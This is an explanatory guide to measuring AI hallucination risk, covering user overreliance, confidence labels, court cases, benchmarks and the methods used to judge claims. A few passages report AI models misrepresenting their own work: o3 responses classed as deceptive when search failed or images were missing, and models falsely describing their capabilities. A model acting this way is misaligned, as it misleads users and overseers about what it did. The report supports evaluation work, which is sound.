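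In a second round with 179 people, the team varied the length of the explanations. The shortest were about nine words, such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]", and the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors (0.54 for the longest, 0.57 for the shortest). On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. If a tool's users resemble these participants, a risk assessment should give little weight to the assumption that users will check the output.

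The models were older, the questions were deliberately hard, and participants had little to judge by except the model's own text. In the closest follow-up, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers by the DeepSeek-R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

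| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures only partly support this, because people who read the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw none. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so chance could account for every difference in the right-hand column. Showing arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

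Two other experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Personalized to Persuade* found no link between the length of a chatbot's answers and how persuasive they were, though length varied mainly as a side effect of other changes. Neither experiment repeats the one Steyvers and colleagues ran on length, which remains the main evidence for their finding.

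There is much broader evidence that people have difficulty spotting errors. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question on gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers contained gross errors. One said to water a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high. People rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the right ones 3.78. Among those who also saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points when they learned that the answer was wrong, but nobody tells users this outside an experiment.

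### Expressed uncertainty

One remedy is for the tool to say when it is unsure. Models seldom do this unprompted, possibly because the people whose ratings guide post-training prefer answers that sound certain, an explanation cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were least confident in answers worded "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". When the team kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, and the result comes from filtering existing data, not from testing a working product.

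A product would need a reliable confidence figure to choose the wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears to come from the user. Asking the model whether a proposed answer is true was the least affected method. Steyvers and colleagues used this method to obtain their figures for the trivia questions. Even then, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 9.8 percentage points wider for answers presented as its own.

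An unreliable confidence label can mislead users. In the screenshot experiment, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and it affected them for right and wrong answers alike. Users also disagree about what the label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

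The way an application marks uncertainty also affects how users respond. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at catching its errors. Marking it on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. An assessor should therefore count a confidence display as a safeguard only after user testing shows that it helps people catch more errors.

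### What complaints reveal

User complaints are easy to collect and give evidence of what users expect. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected about three million reviews of 90 AI mobile apps, posted between 2022 and 2024. They used keyword filters to narrow these to about 350,000 that mentioned AI, and then to about 20,000 with phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense". Two researchers read 1,000 of these and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination.

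Wrong facts made up 38% of the confirmed reports, nonsensical or irrelevant answers 25%, and invented details 15%. Many people were using these apps as reference works, since they complained about wrong historical dates, addresses and product specifications. Some of the other reports were about endless repetition or a work assistant that lapsed into slang, which most definitions of hallucination would exclude. Reviews of educational apps contained confirmed reports more often (60 of the 150 read) than reviews of general chatbots did (75 of 250). The difference may reflect higher expectations as much as more errors.

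The paper's headline figure is that 1.75% of the filtered reviews report a hallucination. This is a minimum, because it divides the 350 reports found by all 20,000 filtered reviews, and people read only 1,000 of them. Massenon and colleagues describe those 1,000 in one place as a random sample from each app category and in another as the reviews that software ranked highest. If the sample was random, the best estimate would be 35% of the filtered reviews, or about 7,000. If the software chose them, the total is at least 350 but otherwise unknown. Shoufan and Esmaeil nevertheless repeat the 1.75% as the share of AI error reports that concern hallucinations.

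The star ratings have a similar flaw. Reviews that reported a hallucination averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI, but part of that gap exists because the ranking software favoured angry reviews with few stars.

Whatever the right percentage is, it counts reviews and doesn't measure the share of answers that were false. Complaints also miss the errors that matter most, because users can only report errors they notice. The paper's examples, a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England and a dog with five legs, are easy to notice. The pupil who memorises the Canal Lamps Act has no reason to leave a bad review. Even users who do notice an error rarely write one. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about four in five chatbot users recalled at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. A low complaint rate therefore shows only that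 few users both noticed an error and reported it.

### Whether disclaimers lower expectations

Most chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes. The screenshot experiment is weak evidence that such a warning may have little effect. Every medical answer in it, right or wrong, told the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated these answers 3.60 for accuracy, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the subject, but even together they made little difference.

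In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide whether a customer was entitled to believe an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to the law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that said the opposite, but Moffatt did not open it. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars and, as Business Law Today reports, held that a consumer cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another.

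The correct information was one click away, which is more than most disclaimers offer, but this did not protect the airline. The decision leaves open whether a contract term would have protected it. Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them, as shown by a passage quoted in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, a Georgia court reached the opposite result. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law he had to show that a reader could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts". The court held that no reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could have understood it that way. *ChatGPT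 Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl knew chatbots hallucinate and had seen OpenAI's warnings. He also knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began, and he established within 90 minutes that the claim was false. The ABA Journal adds that ChatGPT had at first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and that Riehl never published the accusation.

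The warnings mattered in *Walters* because the reader had seen them, understood them and had other grounds for doubt. Moffatt was an ordinary customer on an official website, with no such grounds. An assessor should ask whether the tool's typical user is more like that reader or more like Moffatt. Users of a school tutor, a benefits helpline or a shop's chatbot are usually more like Moffatt.

Later rulings have been less favorable to companies, though none settles the question. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that a German court had held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and that Google was contesting the ruling. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that by October two German courts had treated AI answers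 as the platform's own speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google failed to end a US defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements by its AI. That ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right.

### Questions for the assessor

- Who uses the tool, including people its designers did not have in mind, and what do they already know about the subject?
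- Which parts of the output will they repeat, memorise or act on, and which parts do they know to be invented?
- Where fact and fiction mix, how does a user learn which is which?
- Could a typical user spot a wrong answer without looking anything up, and has anyone tested this with real users?
- What do the tone, the length of the answers, the links and any confidence labels suggest about reliability, and does the measured error rate bear that out?
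- When do users see the disclaimer, and what do they do differently afterwards?
- If nobody complains about an error, how would the developer find out about it?

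## Choosing the test questions and the rate to report

Once an assessor knows who uses the tool and what they take as fact, the next step is to choose test questions and a way to count wrong answers. Either choice can change the result more than switching models would.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced, is a useful example because the company tested it in several ways. The figures below are for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and two of the company's charts, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

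| Questions | Search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts (LongFact) | Off | False claims | 1.1% |
| Specific people, places and things (LongFact) | Off | False claims | 1.4% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | Off | False claims | 3.7% |
| Real ChatGPT prompts | On | False claims, major or minor | 4.5% |
| Real ChatGPT prompts | On | Answers with at least one major false claim | 4.8% |
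| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Off | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% |

Both 1.1% and 40% are accurate hallucination rates for this model, depending on the test questions. LongFact and FActScore are public question sets that call for long answers, which mostly leave open which facts the model includes. SimpleQA questions each require a specific fact.

### Choices that fix the number in advance

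Real prompts show what people ask, including vague and misspelt questions that a test writer is unlikely to think of. But they come without correct answers, so someone has to check every claim in the reply, and they may contain private information. Questions written for a test can come with an answer key, which makes marking much less work. The writer has to guess what users will ask, though, and tends to write clearer questions than users do.

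The assessor also has to decide how hard the questions should be. If a tool is right 98% of the time on typical questions, a test of 200 will turn up about four errors, which is too few to study. Hard questions turn up more errors, but the error rate will be higher than the one ordinary users see.

The test should use the same search setting as the product. The table above doesn't show how much search helped GPT-5, because the questions differ from row to row. It does show that the choice of questions can matter more than search, since the model made fewer false claims about broad concepts without search than on real prompts with it. To measure the effect of search, an assessor has to ask the tool the same questions with and without search, as OpenAI did with LongFact and FActScore.

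Another case to test is a failed search. When OpenAI switched off its models' browsing tools or made them return error codes, it classed 61% of the responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In a later version of this test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

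Most tests start a new conversation for every question, so they miss errors that carry over from one answer to the next. A pupil may ask a tutoring tool ten questions in a row, and if the second answer is wrong, the model may base the next eight on it. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes OpenAI's mental health tests, which simulate a user who responds to what the model has just written. An assessor could test a tutoring tool in the same way.

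Test results also depend on a model's settings. Many models let the developer choose how long they reason before answering. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the best score a model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. A school whose free tool runs at the lowest level should not expect the same result.

### Counting claims or counting answers

For long answers, there are two common rates:

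claim-level error rate = false claims / all checked claims

response-level error rate = answers with at least one false claim / all answers

Suppose a tool writes ten sets of revision notes with ten claims in each, and ten of the hundred claims are false. The claim-level rate is 10% wherever the errors fall. The response-level rate, which is the share of sets with at least one error, depends on how the errors are spread. If all ten errors are in one set, it is also 10%, and nine pupils out of ten have notes they can trust. If there is one error in each set, it is 100%.

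Claim-level and response-level error rates can rank models differently. On real ChatGPT prompts, 12.7% of o3's claims were false, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's answers contained a major false claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Besides the clustering of errors, the definitions differ, because OpenAI counted minor errors in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate.

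An assessor who needs both the claim-level rate and the share of answers that contain an error has to count both, because the formula for independent errors does not reliably convert one into the other. That formula is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the claim-level rate and n is the number of claims in an answer. The same chart shows that gpt-5-thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer, which implies about 7.5 claims in all. With r at 4.5%, the formula gives 29% of answers containing an error, but the reported figure is 4.8%. For o3, the formula gives 70%, and the reported figure is 22.0%. The result is about six times too high for one model and three times too high for the other, so no single correction factor would fix it.

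A response-level rate also falls if the model makes fewer claims per answer. The faster version of GPT-5, gpt-5-main, gave 44% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-4o, but its answers also contained about a sixth fewer claims. OpenAI reported the number of correct claims alongside the error rates, which lets readers see this. Doing the same would be a good practice for other testers.

The response-level rate suits uses where someone relies on the whole text, such as a court filing. The claim-level rate is closer to the risk for a reader who takes one date from a long handout.

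### AA-Omniscience and its formulas

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark to measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which neither of these rates shows. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

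An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one web page and has little to do with knowing Python. Only an expert in the field should know the answers, so the team also tried the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure they were hard.

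The models answer from memory, without search or documents. Their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Many products don't include this instruction, and the same model may guess more often there.

A model judge then sorts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the correct answer is 24.8.

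| Grade | Symbol | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | c | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | p | 25 |
| Incorrect | i | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | a | A statement that the model is not certain of the value |

A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted. The benchmark therefore treats a clearly hedged guess as an abstention, which fits the narrower definitions of hallucination. From the four counts, Jackson and colleagues calculate three measures:

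accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A right answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, and an abstention leaves it unchanged, so the benchmark does not reward guessing the way plain accuracy does. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, including abstentions.

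### How the measure changes the ranking

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 30 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 60.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 30% | A |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% | 10% | B |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 44% | 25% | B |
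| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 80% | 14% | B |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | 20 | B |
| The same index with half a point off per wrong answer | 30 | 25 | A |

The last row uses a milder penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version. The two models tie when a wrong answer loses two-thirds of a point. By the rule t = L/(1 + L), that penalty suits users who want an answer whenever the model is at least 40% confident. A novelist collecting ideas for period detail might be such a user and prefer Model A. A pupil revising alone is better off with Model B, because she will go back to the textbook after an "I don't know" but not after a wrong answer.

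The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Model A correctly answers the ten questions it used to abstain on, so that it now gets 60 right and 40 wrong. It makes no more mistakes than before, yet its hallucination rate rises from 80% to 100%. The rate is useful for studying how a model responds when it lacks the right answer, but on its own it is a poor guide to how many false answers users will see.

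Other testers use "hallucination rate" for a different fraction. OpenAI reports a 40% rate for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA. This is evidently a share of all questions, since the model got 55% right, leaving 5% for everything else. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, the same answers give a rate of 40/45, or 89%.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused to answer every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which gives index scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its index score was about −6, higher than GPT-5's.

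Scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version since October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum effort setting with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two versions are not directly comparable because the company removed questions that had become too easy, but this lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the rise.

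The leader's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers were wrong. In total, 21% of its answers were not correct. Its hallucination rate is the share of those that were wrong, which is about 12/21, or 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The lowest hallucination rate on the same page is 4%, for two Gemini 4 models.

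About one in eight of the leading model's answers was wrong, although its hallucination rate is 57%, so a reader who saw only the rates could think it makes things up far more often than it does. The two Gemini models, at 4%, are still more cautious, because that rate means they were wrong on at most 4% of all questions. But neither is among the top three by net score, where third place is 64, so they can have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%. Its name suggests a very small model, which can't have memorised much, so it presumably gets that rate by abstaining most of the time.

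### What AA-Omniscience can show about a domain

At launch, models from three laboratories led the six domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

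Newer models have replaced all of these, so the names no longer help a buyer, but it still matters that an overall ranking did not identify the best model for a particular subject. Artificial Analysis still publishes a chart of results by domain, coloured from green for the best model in each domain to red for the worst. Because each domain has its own scale, the colours can help someone choose between models for a legal tool, but not judge whether models are more reliable in law than in health.

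The company has made a tenth of the questions public, so anyone can rerun the test on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.991, but this holds only for the overall score. The public set has 600 questions, averaging 100 per domain and 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it for domain results.

The full set also has gaps. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025, the year of publication, so the benchmark is weak evidence of whether a tax assistant knows this year's allowances. It also doesn't test long answers, conversations or search. AA-Omniscience is a good way to shortlist models for an application, but it doesn't replace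 testing the application itself.

### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

OpenAI has something that few assessors have, which is a vast supply of real prompts. In August 2026, for the update of GPT-5.6, it reported results on three sets of them:

- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations in which facts matter a lot.
- **User-flagged:** conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error.
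- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

OpenAI uses a model judge with web access to look for factual errors in the answers, and reports error rates per claim and per response. It warns that these rates do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use, because the company chose the prompts to bring out hallucinations.

The size of an improvement also depends on the prompt set. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, had a factual error rate more than 60% lower than that of the older GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 60% lower on all three. These are relative reductions, so an assessor also needs the older model's error rate to estimate risk. For example, a 60% reduction would lower a rate of 20% to 8%, or a rate of 5% to 2%.

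The cards for the GPT-6 models are narrower. In September 2026, OpenAI reported hallucination results for GPT-6 Astra only on the user-flagged conversations, and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists only that test under hallucinations. OpenAI now checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low effort settings. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in ordinary use.

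A test set built from user-flagged conversations will, like complaints in app reviews, include few of the plausible inventions that fool people. It may also make new models look better than they are. Every conversation is in the set because an earlier model got it wrong, and some of those failures were chance errors that the same model would not repeat on a second try. If the set includes GPT-5.6 Sol's own failures, the comparison with Astra is biased against Sol.

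Counting repeated errors is still useful for anyone who runs an application. A school that records every mistake its teachers report, and tests each new version of the tool on the same questions, will at least know whether the supplier has fixed those mistakes.

On Astra's launch page, OpenAI lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This benchmark appears to measure false statements by the model about its own abilities, such as claiming access to a tool it doesn't have. OpenAI lists it with the alignment tests, and says elsewhere on the page that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores. If that is what the benchmark measures, the 4.2% doesn't show how often Astra gets a date or a dosage wrong.

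The number was also unstable. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that archived copies of the page from launch day first gave Astra's rate as 4.2% and later as 2%, and that by the next evening it was 4.2% again. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not state how many questions the benchmark contains. Without that count, nobody outside the company can judge whether 2% and 4.2% are really different.

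### False premises in health, finance and law

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) consists of 400 questions that take something untrue for granted, which none of the tests so far deliberately includes. There are 200 on health and 100 each on finance and law, with half in each domain basic and half advanced. Each begins with "As we know", followed by a false statement and then a question. In one health example, the false statement is that the first successful organ transplant was a heart (it was a kidney), and the question is who performed the first successful heart transplant.

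The team, from Eindhoven University of Technology, tested GPT-5 and five open models. They used a model to judge whether someone reading the answer would realise that the premise was false. The table shows the percentage of questions whose answers passed this test.

| Domain and level | Average of six models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Health, basic | 79.5% | 90% |
| Health, advanced | 64.7% | 87% |
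| Finance, basic | 91.7% | 96% |
| Finance, advanced | 71.7% | 82% |
| Law, basic | 70.0% | 94% |
| Law, advanced | 76.0% | 92% |

All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The differences between domains are also uncertain, because the facts for each domain came from separate sources and finance and law had only 50 questions per level. In law, the models did worse on the basic questions on average. One possible reason, according to Szelestey and colleagues, is that training data contain many legal myths, such as the belief that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason. But GPT-5 and the largest Qwen model did slightly better on the basic questions, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

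The ranking changed depending on how the team treated failed responses. Some models returned nothing, repeated the prompt or printed stray formatting instructions, and the team at first counted these responses as wrong. GPT-5 then came first with an average of 90.2%, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 73.3%. When the team removed every question on which a model had failed this way, Qwen's average rose to 94.7%, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.4%. The published percentages imply that only 225 of the 400 questions remained.

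An assessor should count empty replies separately, because neither version is quite right for an application. An empty reply misleads nobody, so it shouldn't count as a hallucination, but dropping the question hides the tool's failure. In law, many of the failures involved police powers or rights during detention, where a model's safety filters may have blocked the answer. Users of a legal help tool might well ask about these topics.

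This test also marks a model wrong for leaving a false premise uncorrected, even if its answer contains nothing false. A model fails, for example, if it names the surgeon who performed the first successful heart transplant but doesn't mention kidneys. All six models failed a question that called the cash-to-revenue ratio a common measure of solvency and then asked about the debt-to-equity ratio. They also all failed a question whose premise was that glucosamine has no effect on lifespan, but the evidence for such an effect comes mainly from observational studies, so the question itself may be at fault. Failing to correct a premise can leave a pupil misinformed, but an assessor should record it separately from inventing a reason why Parliament passed the Canal Lamps Act, which is a different kind of failure.

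In a smaller experiment, Szelestey and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B the questions with and without the false premise and checked the facts in its longer answers. The average number of correct facts hardly changed, at 7.70 with the premise and 7.65 without, although in health it fell from 9.28 to 8.48. This suggests that, in this one model, a false premise tends to go uncorrected without making the rest of the answer much less accurate. The confident wording of the questions also made the test harder, since earlier research cited in the paper found that models resist a falsehood less often when the user sounds sure of it. Pupils who write "I think" or "is it true that" are likely to be corrected more often.

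### Building a test set for one application

Suppose a school wants to assess an AI history tutor. The assessor first collects real questions, from the tool's logs if pupils already use it or from a trial with one class if they don't, and then sorts them by type. In this made-up example, 70% of the questions are on standard textbook topics, 20% ask for minor or local details, and 10% contain a false premise.

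A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 30 with a false premise. The assessor can instead test 100 of each type and weight the results afterwards:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

where each w is a type's share of real use and each r is the error rate on that type. If the tutor gets 2% of the textbook questions wrong, 20% of the local ones and 30% of those with a false premise, the plain average over the 300 test questions is 17.3%. The weighted rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%. That is the estimate of what pupils meet, while the separate rates tell the school what to warn them about. This settles the choice between typical and hard questions, since the test can contain both as long as the assessor knows how common each type is.

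If the logs contain too few false-premise questions, the assessor can write more using the method behind AdversaRiskQA. Each item starts from a fact in a reliable source, such as the rule in the Factory Act of 1833 that barred children under nine from most textile mills. The assessor turns the fact into a false but believable claim (the Act barred all children from mills) and adds a question that a pupil might ask next, such as who did the children's work afterwards. A second person then checks the item against the source. Not every question should open with "As we know", because pupils vary in how sure they sound.

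Some test questions should be unanswerable. For example, a pupil may ask about a photograph of a worksheet when the photograph failed to upload, and the right response is to say that the picture is missing. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 by removing the images from questions about charts. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

For every question, the assessor writes down the correct answer, its source and the source's date, and decides whether the tool may abstain. For long answers such as revision notes, the assessor names the reference works the judges will use to check each claim. If a rule varies by location, the assessor should leave the location out of some questions to test whether the tool asks for it.

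The test then has to run on the product that pupils use, with its usual instructions, search and effort setting, and with follow-up questions if pupils ask them. The school should keep some of the questions private, because a supplier who has seen them could tune the tool to them without making it any better at history. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of its questions because developers could train on the rest if they were public.

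The assessor should choose the main rate before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to prefer a flattering one. For short answers, the report to the school should give the number of correct, partly correct, wrong and unattempted answers for each type of question, and list any failed replies separately. For long answers, it should give the number of false claims, the total number of claims and the number of answers with at least one error. It should also include the tool's version, its settings and the date, so that the school can repeat the test after the next update.

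## Judging the answers and knowing how certain the rate is

Judging answers to short factual questions mostly means comparing each reply with the answer key, which is all that AA-Omniscience's model judge has to do. A set of revision notes has no single correct version, so the judges have to split it into claims, look for evidence on each claim, label the claim, and settle their disagreements. They will make some mistakes, so the final rate needs a correction as well as a margin of error.

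### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. A system's score is the average share of supported facts in its biographies, excluding cases where it declined to answer. ChatGPT at the time scored 58%. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have lost much of the detail.

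Suppose a history tutor writes that the Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed forty inspectors. This sentence contains at least three claims: the date, the age rule and the number of inspectors. Only the last is false, because the Act appointed four.

The rate depends on how finely the judges split an answer into claims. SAFE, a 2024 method from the LongFact team, checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE split text too finely. It turned a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims like this are nearly always true, so they lower the error rate without making the answer better. SAFE also extracted statements that nobody could check, such as "I am 1000%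 better." VeriScore keeps only claims about events or states that someone could verify, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

A splitter can also leave claims out. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026 and used a model to extract 98,020 claims from them. Two annotators checked the extraction on 100 summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody judged those facts, so if they were wrong more often than the extracted claims, the published error rate is too low.

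### Finding evidence and choosing a label

The next step is to look for evidence, and the judges need a rule for claims that the evidence does not settle. *ElementCheck* (2026) and *OpenFC* (2026), two checkers that search the web, have separate labels for such claims. The older methods count them as unsupported.

| Method | Evidence | Labels | Where unsettled claims go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Wikipedia | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Not supported |
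| Song and colleagues | Titles and excerpts of up to ten Google results | Supported, unsupported | Unsupported |
| *ElementCheck* | Google results | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence | Not enough evidence, even if sources conflict |
| *OpenFC* | Web pages up to a set date | Supported, refuted, not enough information, conflicting evidence | One of the last two labels |
| Xu and colleagues | The pages that the answer cites | Clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect, omitted | Ambiguous or omitted, both counted as unsupported |

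The rule for what counts as an error can affect the error rate more than anything the model does. Before merging their labels, Song and colleagues had people check 320 AI-written claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% unsettled. The error rate is therefore 2.8% if only contradicted claims count as errors and 45% if all unsupported claims do. Some of the unsettled claims were too vague to check, such as one about a systematic review that didn't say which review. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim. It is safest to report contradicted and unsettled claims separately.

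In a faithfulness check, a claim missing from the source counts as an error, but only if the judges have the whole source. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in Google's summaries. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, conflicted with each other on 1.4% and didn't mention the other 7.0%. But the software didn't collect pages from social media or from YouTube, the most frequently cited site, so pages the judge never saw may have supported some of the 7.0%.

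Claims marked as errors are worth checking again. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims by Perplexity, an AI search engine, that annotators had marked as unsupported. Five were matters of opinion, the annotators had mislabeled three, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

### Settling disagreements and giving judges a list

At least two people should label the same sample without seeing each other's labels. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of claims on which they match, but this looks high whenever most claims are true. If two judges each marked 8% of claims false at random, they would still agree 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

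kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If these judges agreed on 96% of claims, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

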